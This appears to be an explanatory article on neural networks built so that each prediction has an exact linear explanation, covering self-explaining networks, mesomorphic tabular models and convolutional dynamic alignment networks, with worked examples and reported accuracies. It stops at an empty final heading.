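# Neural networks designed so that each prediction comes with an exact, readable linear explanation

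## How a network's output can be split into contributions from its input

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes on examples. An image classifier takes the colour values of a photograph's pixels and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "goldfinch" or "gazelle". The computation runs through many layers and often millions of weights, so reading the weights does not reveal why a photograph received a high goldfinch score. Most research on this problem applies explanation procedures, known as post-hoc methods, to a finished network. A smaller line of research builds networks whose own computation serves as the explanation. These networks multiply the input by a matrix that itself depends on the input, and the products show how much each pixel, word or graph node added to the output.

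### Linear models

Splitting a network's output into contributions from its input is modeled on the linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, a spam filter with three features might receive a message that has four exclamation marks, a known sender and two links.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
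| Known sender (1 = yes) | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Links | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Score | | | 2 |

Each contribution is the value times the weight, and the three contributions add up to the score. Nothing else enters the calculation, so the table fully accounts for the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products to debug predictions.

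Many linear models also add a constant, called the bias. If the filter adds −0.5 to every message's score, the score in the example becomes 1.5, and the −0.5 doesn't come from any feature. This does little harm in a linear model because the constant is the same for every message.

### The linear map inside a ReLU network

The most common networks for images place a simple function between their layers, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For any one input, then, each ReLU acts as a multiplication by 1 or by 0. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros for input x. A network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and biases b₁ and b₂ computes

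f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = [W₂ D(x) W₁] x + [W₂ D(x) b₁ + b₂].

The first bracket is a matrix W(x) and the second a remainder b(x), so that f(x) = W(x)x + b(x). The same substitution works layer by layer in deeper networks. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) carries it out for any depth and any activation function made of straight pieces. The paper also shows that all inputs that switch on the same units lie in one convex region of the input space and share one linear classifier.

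For example, a small network could have two hidden units, z₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1 and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1, and the output 0.5·ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂). Message A is the one above, and message B has one exclamation mark, a known sender and four links. Message A switches on only the first unit, while message B switches on both.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 4) |
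| Weights W(x) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) | (−1.5, 1, 2.5) |
| Contributions | 2, −1, 1 | −1.5, 1, 10 |
| Sum of contributions | 2 | 9.5 |
| Remainder b(x) | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Output | 1.5 | 7 |

In the same network, an exclamation mark raises the score of message A and lowers that of message B. Within each region, W(x) equals the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Standard software computes it in one backward pass. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges the full decomposition as a matrix with one row per class. Each input feature has a column containing gradient times input, a last column combines all bias terms, and each row sums exactly to the logit of its class.

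So every ordinary ReLU network already has an exact linear account of each output. This account explains little because the input contributions leave out part of the output and the weights are usually unreadable.

### The bias remainder

In message B the features contribute 9.5 and the output is 7. The remaining −2.5 comes from biases inside the network. Unlike the constant in a linear model, this amount changes with the input, because the input determines which hidden units pass their bias on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that leaving out the bias seems harmless for a linear model, but the effect compounds in a deep network, where every neuron may have one. They also count the constants added by batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages stored during training. In practical networks these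 constants were often much larger than the explicit biases.

Reporting the remainder as a separate item would make the sum exact, but the remainder has no natural place on a picture of the input. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) discusses a photograph of a gazelle to which VGG-16, a standard image network, gives a gazelle score of 23.7. One of many ways to split this score is to add the contributions of the activations at layer 6 to the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16, which are attached to layers deep in the network.

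Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map with one number per input feature can, in general, both allow the output to be recovered and stay constant within a region where the network is linear. A linear function of D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias), but such a map has only D numbers. Networks without biases are among the exceptions they list. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the gradient times the input exactly.

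The remainder matters more in some networks than in others. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found cases where the remainder made up most of the gap between the two highest logits.

### Weights that look like noise

Removing the biases does not make W(x) readable. Drawn as an image, an ordinary classifier's weights for the class "gazelle" form speckles that only roughly follow the animal. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) examined how stable these weights are. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. The researchers left open whether the speckles mark scattered pixels that are central to the decision or are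 essentially meaningless local variation.

Later work tends to attribute the speckle to the network itself. Depth is one factor. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that the gradients of plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as layers are added. That analysis covers networks before training, and connections that let signals skip layers greatly reduce the effect. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues studied trained networks, keeping architecture and training settings fixed and varying only how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On three image datasets, they found that networks with a sharper bend had gradients with more fine-grained variation, which they take as evidence that the speckle reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail.

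If that is right, cleaning up the picture afterwards makes it less faithful to the network. SmoothGrad produces cleaner maps by averaging the network's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, but Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that such a map describes a smoother substitute for the network. They call this discrepancy the explanation gap. The alternative is to change the network so that its exact weights are readable.

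### Two design aims

Networks in this field are therefore designed to leave no remainder and to make W(x) resemble the pattern in the input that drove the decision.

A network is dynamic linear if it computes its output as W(x)x, where x is the input and W(x) is a matrix that depends on x. The entries of W(x) are called dynamic weights. Because the matrix can change with the input, the network need not be a linear function. A stack of dynamic linear layers is also dynamic linear, because multiplying the layers' matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network.

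Dynamic weights can differ from the gradient. If a unit's output x² is read as x times x, the dynamic weight is x and the contribution is x², which is the full output. The gradient is 2x, and multiplying it by the input gives 2x², twice the output. They differ because the gradient also counts how the weight changes with the input. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, list where the two are equal, such as in ReLU and convolutional layers, and where they differ, such as in attention and layer normalisation. Where they differ, an exact explanation needs the dynamic weights.

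A contribution map holds the product of each input value and its dynamic weight for one output. For class j it is s_j(x) = w_j(x) ⊙ x, where w_j(x) is row j of the matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For images, one usually adds the contributions across colour channels to get one number per pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe side effects of this multiplication. A pixel with value zero always contributes zero, so if black is encoded as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. Sharp edges in the photograph can also produce sharp edges in the map even where the weights have none.

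Completeness means that the contributions add up exactly to the output being explained. The literature also uses the word in other senses. Sundararajan and colleagues require the contributions to add up to the difference between the output and the output for a chosen reference input. Armenta separates the sum property from the stronger requirement that an explanation determine how the network behaves near the input. Completeness is only one narrow, checkable part of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. For example, an explanation that assigns a third of the score to each of three features is complete regardless of how the model computed the score.

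The second aim, resemblance, needs a measure. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(w, x) = wᵀx / (‖w‖ ‖x‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A weight vector is aligned with its input when their cosine similarity is high. The linear spam filter above is complete but poorly aligned, because its weights (0.5, −3, 1.5) and the message (4, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Weights of (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) would have a similarity of 1, and anyone looking at them would see the message, scaled down.

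Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a model's weights to align with its input, even if the model is linear. Suppose one feature measures a signal plus some background and a second measures the background alone. The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly, but the second feature contains no signal and still gets a weight equal in magnitude to the first. Böhle and colleagues cite this problem of distractors, such as the background in a photograph, as a reason to force alignment during training. A design can create what the field calls alignment pressure by capping the length of the weights. The dot product equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x), so a unit can then reach its largest output only by aligning its weights with its input.

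### Post-hoc methods for comparison

Five post-hoc methods recur as points of comparison:

- Input times gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output at that value.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
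- GradCAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that matter for a class.
- LIME fits a simple, readable model to the network's predictions in the neighbourhood of one input.
- Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, applies to transformers, networks whose layers mix information between words or image patches according to computed attention weights. It multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, after adding an identity matrix to each for the connections that carry a layer's input past it.

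### The grid pointing game

Nobody knows the true importance of each pixel, so researchers test explanations indirectly. The grid pointing game creates a situation in which the right location is known. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, adapted it from an earlier test. The experimenter picks images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, tiles them into an n by n grid in which no class occurs twice, and feeds the grid to the network as one image. For each class in the grid, the explanation method produces a map for that class's logit. The localisation score is

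L = (positive contribution inside the class's own tile) / (positive contribution in all n² tiles).

If the four tiles of a 2 by 2 grid receive positive contributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first tile shows the class in question, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its contributions evenly on an n by n grid scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid and about 0.11 for a 3 by 3 grid. Attention rollout yields the same map for every class, so on 2 by 2 grids it averages 0.25, the chance level.

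Confident images matter because if the network cannot classify a tile on its own, the map may have no evidence to locate there. The score also ignores negative contributions. To partly account for them, Böhle and colleagues in 2023 averaged most ImageNet maps over patches of 15 by 15 pixels before scoring, so that neighbouring positive and negative values could cancel. An accurate explanation can still score low because, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) notes, two dogs of different breeds in one grid can influence each other's logits.

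### Removing the least important pixels

The other recurring test checks how an explanation ranks pixels. The experimenter gradually removes pixels in order of their contribution to a class, lowest first, and records the network's probability for that class. If the ranking is right, the first pixels removed counted against the class or hardly mattered, so the probability should hold steady or rise at first. An explanation is better if more pixels can be removed before the probability falls.

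Blacking out pixels creates artificial edges that confuse the network wherever they fall. Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the most important pixels first on VGG-16, and for several explanation methods this changed the output about as much as removing random pixels did. Removing the least important pixels first partly separates the effect of these edges from the loss of real evidence, though the altered images still differ from anything in the training data. *How to Probe* (2025) uses both the grid pointing game and pixel deletion to compare networks that differ only in how they were trained.

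## Self-explaining neural networks: a second network supplies the coefficients

The most direct way to build a network of the form W(x)x is to let an ordinary network output the weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, took this route. Their design, the self-explaining neural network or SENN, computes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

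One network, h, turns the input into k numbers called concepts, each measuring how strongly some feature is present. A second network, θ, reads the same input and outputs one coefficient per concept. A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each class. The products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) form a complete explanation. If h(x) = x, the concepts are the raw inputs and the SENN is dynamic linear, with W(x) = θ(x). If h is a learned network, the explanation divides the output exactly among the concepts, but not among the pixels.

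### Why unconstrained coefficients explain nothing

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that without further constraints this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. The linear form rules out almost no functions, because for any function f and any input x whose first feature x₁ is not zero, setting the first coefficient to f(x)/x₁ and all others to 0 reproduces f(x) exactly.

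*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. If the output is x₁ + 3x₂, the true effects are 1 and 3. At the input (2, 4), the output is 14, and at least two sets of coefficients produce that value.

| | Coefficients | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1, 3 | 2, 12 | 14 |
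| Degenerate solution | 7, 0 | 14, 0 | 14 |

A network that uses the degenerate solution everywhere predicts perfectly, but its complete explanation attributes none of the output to x₂, even though x₂ affects it. If x₂ rises from 4 to 5, the output rises by 3, and the coefficient of x₁ has to rise from 7 to 8.5 to account for the increase.

### The stability penalty

The coefficients of a linear model describe effects because they stay fixed while the features change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for the same behaviour in the neighbourhood of each input. For every input x₀ there must be a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that

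‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x closer to x₀ than δ.

Near x₀, the coefficients may therefore change at most L times as much as the concepts do. L can differ from one input to another.

This condition is hard to enforce directly, so training uses a substitute. If the coefficients were constant, the gradient of the output would be θᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of h, a matrix of the rates at which each concept changes with each input value. The penalty measures how far the network departs from that:

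L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

- ∇f(x) is how the output really changes when the input changes slightly.
- θ(x)ᵀJ(x) is how the output would change if the concepts moved and the coefficients stayed fixed.
- The difference, by the product rule, is the sum of hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), which is the part of the change that comes from the coefficients themselves.

In the example above, the gradient is (1, 3). The true coefficients incur no penalty, and the degenerate ones incur √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7. The full training loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h. L_y is the classification error, λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy, and ξL_h is a further penalty on the concepts.

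A low penalty does not guarantee the stability condition. For example, a ReLU network without biases is a SENN with h(x) = x and the gradient as its coefficients, so its penalty is zero, but its coefficients can jump when the input crosses from one linear region into another. Training also lowers only the average penalty over the training examples, so the penalty on a particular new input can still be high.

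### Learned concepts

Raw inputs work as concepts when there are few of them and each has a meaning, as in a medical record. For images, where single pixels don't work as concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train h as an autoencoder. Another network reconstructs the image from the concepts, and L_h measures the reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty encourages the model to describe each image with few concepts. The reader learns what a concept stands for by looking at the training images that activate it most.

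On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When a SENN misclassified a deer as a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

The reader still has to guess what a concept means from examples. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), who propose pseudo-linear models with user-chosen features in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, doubt that SENNs add much. They argue that an ordinary classifier already combines learned features linearly in its last layer, and that a SENN adds a second black box to produce the coefficients.

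### Accuracy

On MNIST, an easy dataset, the stability penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of criminal reoffending, a SENN with h(x) = x reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, a SENN reached 78.56%.

Later authors often quote the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) gives as 78.5%, compared with 93% to 95% for other networks. The gap is partly due to size. The 2018 model had two convolutional layers for the concepts and five for the coefficients, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered its accuracy normal for a regularised model of that size. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) reports 84.50% on CIFAR-10 for a SENN built on ResNet-18, a larger standard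 image network, and 58.55% on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Size may not be the whole reason, because a competing concept-based design with the same ResNet-18 reached 91.68% on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over four runs, of 77.8% for a SENN and 84.7% for a plain network. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the SENN scored 84.2% and the plain network 90.4%, while on sketches from the QuickDraw dataset both scored about 85%. The SENN's explanations also involved more concepts than those of the paper's own design, and at low thresholds most of the concepts counted as relevant.

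### How the 2018 study tested the explanations

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features one at a time and correlated the drop in the predicted class's probability with the features' relevance scores. In a SENN, they removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which subtracts exactly that feature's contribution from the logit. The additive form alone therefore gives a SENN an advantage on this test.

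The stability test searched near each input for the largest ratio of the change in the coefficients to the change in the concepts. For post-hoc methods, it used the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. SENNs had much lower ratios than all the post-hoc methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides an output among features by a rule from game theory. The search could follow gradients for SENNs but was limited to 40 to 200 queries for the other methods, so it was more likely to miss their worst cases. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, raising λ increased stability but lowered accuracy, although some penalty often gave better accuracy than none.

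With learned concepts, however, this ratio can overstate the model's stability. If a small change to an image shifts the concepts a lot, the denominator grows and the ratio falls.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts directly. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code. For an image x with label y, they picked a target image x_t of a different digit and searched for an altered image x* that minimised

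‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + μ L_y(f(x*), y),

while changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the target, and the second, with weight μ, holds the predicted label in place.

One altered 9 still received the label 9, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. The researchers then ran the attack on the whole test set. In unaltered images, a digit's concepts are much closer to those of its nearest neighbour in the same class than to those of any image in another class. After the attack, the distance to an image of another class was typically smaller than the natural distance within a class, even though the attack chose from only 100 random targets and the natural distances came from comparing all pairs.

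The coefficients θ(x) barely changed, so the penalty had worked as intended. The 2018 measure would even count such a pair of images as very stable, because it divides a small change in θ by a large change in h. Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to resemble those for an image of a 2, and could not explain why they did not.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that a stronger penalty would help. PrototypeDL is another self-explaining network. Its concepts are the distances between an image and a set of learned prototype digits, and its coefficients are constants, so it meets the stability condition perfectly, with L = 0. Zheng and colleagues altered an image of a 2 that was at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype 2. After the change, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2.

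Neither model limits how fast h may change with the input. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding such a limit or training on attacked images. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) trained concept bottleneck models on attacked images. These models first predict concepts labelled by people and then derive the class from them. The researchers' attacks could erase or insert concepts without changing the predicted class, and the training made the concepts more robust. They did not test SENNs.

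### Linear models for each row of a table

Setting h(x) = x removes this weakness, because the concepts then change exactly as much as the input. This suits data where every input value already has a meaning. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) uses it for a controller that connects phones to base stations using 13 readings, such as signal strength and load. The SENN earned an average reward of 1.805 per episode, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best existing rule of thumb. Stronger stability penalties lowered the reward.

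*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) introduces Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks (IMNs), which apply the same idea to tables in general. For each row, a network outputs one weight per column and an intercept. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which favours explanations with few non-zero weights, but it has no stability penalty. On 35 datasets, IMNs did not differ significantly in predictive performance from a comparable black-box network or from CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. The median prediction run took 0.025 seconds, compared with 0.020 for the black-box network. On synthetic data with known feature importance, the explanations scored 0.987 for faithfulness when the true function was linear. When it was non-linear, they scored 0.621, while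 SHAP scored 0.926.

Hammer and colleagues show that the weights can be badly wrong without a stability penalty. They generated data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise and compared the weights at one input with the true local effects.

| | True value | IMN | IMN with added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
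| Mean squared test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The IMN predicted almost perfectly, but nearly all of its output came from the intercept, which belongs to no feature. The L1 penalty encouraged this because both features were small at this input (−0.10 and −0.33), so using the intercept took less total weight. The failure was milder with a different underlying network, which gave effects of 0.488 and 0.702.

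The 2018 penalty would discourage such solutions, but it slows training because it requires differentiating through a gradient, and gradients can be noisy. The added penalty in the table instead grows when the linear model for one row mispredicts the network's output at artificial points between that row and similar rows. Across seven real datasets, it raised the average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.808 to 0.818, although the score fell on two of them.

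Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, restrict the form of the coefficients instead. Their model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼ βⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0.

Each feature has a fixed coefficient βⱼ, which a network gⱼ adjusts using all features except feature j. Because the features are scaled to have an average of zero, βⱼ is exactly the effect of feature j on an average row. This gives each feature one summary number for the whole dataset, which an IMN does not provide. Excluding feature j from gⱼ also rules out the degenerate solution (7, 0), whose first coefficient can only be computed from x₁. It does not determine which feature gets credit for an interaction such as x₁x₂, since the adjustment for either feature can account for it.

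With 200 training examples, NIMO had mean squared errors of 0.024, 0.197 and 0.380 on three synthetic problems, compared with 0.137, 1.188 and 6.308 for IMNs. These problems had the same form as NIMO's model, which favours NIMO. On three real datasets, it performed about as well as the alternatives and was best on one. NIMO cannot learn a term such as x₁² unless the user adds a squared column, so it suits tables for which a linear model is already a reasonable start.

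Photographs have no such columns, so *Q-SENN* (2023), a later self-explaining design for images, still uses learned features. It limits each class to five of them.

In all these designs, readability depends on a penalty or restriction that keeps the coefficients steady and on concepts that already mean something. Unlike these designs, the dynamic alignment units that Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021 push the coefficients to resemble the input by limiting the length of the weight vector. For the input (2, 4) and the output 14, a limit of about 3.13 would rule out the weights (7, 0) and leave only (1.4, 2.8), a scaled copy of the input. Those weights show the input pattern but differ from the true effects, which are 1 and 3.

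## Convolutional dynamic alignment networks

In 2021, Böhle and colleagues built the convolutional dynamic alignment network (CoDA network), an image classifier in which every filter is a dynamic alignment unit. A year later, the same researchers introduced B-cos networks, which kept the argument for alignment, the loss function and the image encoding from CoDA networks. In *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle (2024) presents both as ways to get an exact linear summary with readable weights.

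### The dynamic alignment unit

For an input x with d values, a dynamic alignment unit computes a weight vector and multiplies it by the input:

w(x) = g(ABx + b), output = w(x)ᵀx.

- B is a matrix that compresses the input to r numbers. It has nothing to do with the B in B-cos, which is an exponent.
- A is a matrix that expands the r numbers to d numbers, one for each input value.
- b is a vector of d constants.
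- g keeps the direction of the resulting vector but rescales it so that its length is at most 1.

Training adjusts A, B and b. The constants in b help to set the weights but are not added directly to the output. The unit is therefore dynamic linear, and its inputs' contributions add up exactly to its output.

*Optimising for Interpretability*, the extended version of the 2021 paper, describes two forms of g that set the length explicitly. Unit-norm scaling, g(u) = u/‖u‖, always gives a length of 1. Squashing multiplies this result by ‖u‖²/(1 + ‖u‖²), which leaves long vectors with a length just under 1 and shrinks short ones towards 0. Under both, the output has a ceiling:

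w(x)ᵀx = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(w(x), x) ≤ ‖x‖.

The output can equal ‖x‖ only if the cosine is 1.

For example, let AB = vvᵀ with v = (1, 0), and let b = 0. For the input (3, 4), ABx is (3, 0). Scaling this vector to unit norm gives the weights (1, 0), and squashing it instead gives (0.9, 0).

| Input | Cosine | Output with unit-norm scaling | Output with squashing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 3 | 2.7 | 5 |
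| (5, 0) | 1 | 5 | 4.81 | 5 |

Making the weights longer doesn't raise this unit's output for (3, 4), as it could in an ordinary unit, because g shortens them again. To raise the output, training has to turn v towards the input. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and unit-norm scaling, the output reaches its maximum of 5.

### Why the rank has to be low

A unit can easily align its weights with every input. If AB were the identity matrix and b were 0, unit-norm scaling would give the weights x/‖x‖. The unit's output would then always equal its maximum, ‖x‖, so it would depend only on the input's length.

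The unit's rank, r, prevents this when it is smaller than d. Without b, the weight vector lies in the span of A's r columns, so the unit can align closely only with inputs near that span. Training can therefore get a high average output over many inputs only by fitting that span to their most frequent patterns.

*Optimising for Interpretability* demonstrates this with a unit of rank 3, trained only to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy samples of three MNIST digits. The eigenvectors of AB, which are the vectors whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged, showed the three original digits without the noise. Three directions cannot capture the noise because it differs from sample to sample. The result resembles principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data with a few directions. However, principal component analysis minimises the squared error, while the unit optimises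 only the angle between weights and input.

A low rank also reduces the number of parameters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 input values, so a full matrix would have 331,776 entries. At rank 64, A and B together have 73,728.

In the simplest CoDA classifier, each class has one unit, and training raises the output of the correct class's unit while lowering the outputs of the others. The units therefore store patterns that are both frequent and useful for telling the classes apart. In a noisy version of MNIST, one such classifier mistook a 3 with an extended top stroke for a 5. The weights for class "3" were negative along the extra stroke and did not reproduce the background noise, which was unrelated to the class.

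### From one unit to a network

In an ordinary convolutional network, a filter slides over the image and computes one output for each small patch, using the same weights everywhere. Every filter in a CoDA network is a dynamic alignment unit, so it computes new weights for each patch. The networks in the 2021 work had nine such layers with no ReLUs between them, followed by a step that sums each class's outputs over all positions.

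Let a₁ be the output of the first layer, a₂ that of the second, and so on. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of its units, so the layers collapse into

W(x) = W_L(a_{L−1}) … W₂(a₁) W₁(x).

In a small example with unit-norm scaling, the first layer has two units, with v = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The second layer has one unit, with v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Step | Weights | Result for the input (3, 4) |
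|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 5) |
| Second layer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 5 = 5.8 |
| Both layers combined | 0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.8 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 0.64) | 3.24 + 2.56 = 5.8 |

The first input value contributes 3.24 and the second 2.56. In a real network, standard software can compute the combined weights in one backward pass if it treats the matrices as constants.

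The output of 5.8 is higher than the length of the input, which is 5. A single unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, but two units that both reach that limit pass on a vector √2 times as long. The output of this small network therefore cannot exceed about 7.07. This limit depends on the input and the architecture, and no choice of weights can raise it. The units in every layer have to align with their inputs to come close to it, so a deep network inherits the alignment pressure of its units.

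### Saturation and temperature

Training uses binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), and the loss for the correct class is the negative logarithm of that probability. Raising the correct class's logit always lowers this loss, but the reduction becomes negligible once the probability is close to 1.

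This saturation can remove the pressure to align. Suppose the ceiling for an image is 100. An output of 10, only a tenth of the ceiling, already gives a probability of 0.99995, so training does little to improve the alignment further. Real ceilings can be much higher, since layers with 16 to 64 units can multiply the length of their input by four to eight, even without counting the overlap between patches.

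The remedy is to divide the network's output by a constant T, called the temperature:

loss = BCE(σ(W(x)x / T + b₀), y).

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, σ is the sigmoid function, y is the correct answer for each class and b₀ is a fixed constant. Ignoring b₀, with T = 10 the output of 10 becomes a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. To reach 0.99995 again, the network would need an output of 100, which requires perfect alignment. The temperatures used in practice were 6,400 for a model trained on TinyImageNet (a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes), 100,000 for one trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and a million for one of the CIFAR-10 models.

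On CIFAR-10, raising the temperature improved the localisation score but tended to lower accuracy. The best model, at T = 10, had an accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 93.2% at T = 1,000. *Optimising for Interpretability* takes the gain in localisation as evidence that a readable explanation requires alignment as well as dynamic linearity.

The researchers also tried penalising the average absolute value of the entries of W(x). In that experiment, the contribution maps were noisy without the penalty, and even a small penalty made them much clearer, so limiting the length of the weights is not always enough to produce readable maps. Stronger penalties improved localisation further but made the predictions more fragile when pixels were removed. Higher temperatures did not have this side effect.

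### Six colour channels

Images usually encode each pixel as three values between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. A black pixel then always contributes zero, while a white pixel, (1, 1, 1), can contribute a lot. Training that rewards large outputs would therefore bias the network towards bright regions.

CoDA networks avoid this by adding the negative of the image as three more channels, so that each pixel becomes

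[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b].

Black is now (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six values always add up to 3, so a black object on a white background can appear in the contribution map. The correction is imperfect because the ceiling depends on the vector's length, not its sum. Black and white pixels have a length of 1.73, but a medium grey pixel has a length of 1.22.

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) describes a further advantage of six channels, which is that they give every colour its own direction. With three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as a pure red one (1, 0, 0). Alignment pressure makes the weights match the direction of the input but not its length, so with six channels one can read a colour from the weights and draw them as a colour picture.

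### Accuracy

*Optimising for Interpretability* compares the results of CoDA networks with published results for conventional networks. In the table, "weight bounding" is a way to limit the length of the weights that takes less computation, and "augmentation" means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Dataset | CoDA network | Conventional networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% (unit-norm scaling), 93.2% (squashing), 94.0% (weight bounding) | VGG-19 93.4%, ResNet-110 93.6%, DenseNet 94.8% |
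| TinyImageNet | 54.4% | VGG-16 52.2%, ResNet-110 56.6% |
| TinyImageNet with augmentation | 58.4% | VGG-16 56.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 76.5% | ResNet-50 79.2% |

Another CIFAR-10 network with weight bounding reached 94.1% accuracy. It took learned summaries of 3 by 3 pixel patches as input, so its explanations assign contributions to patches rather than single pixels.

The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet comparisons are only a rough guide, because the conventional networks come from different studies with different training procedures. One wide ResNet reached 63.8% on TinyImageNet, more than any CoDA network. The comparison on 100 ImageNet classes is better controlled, because the researchers trained the ResNet-50 with the same procedure as the CoDA network. Over four training runs, the ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 79.2%, more than two percentage points above the CoDA network's.

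### Tests of the explanations

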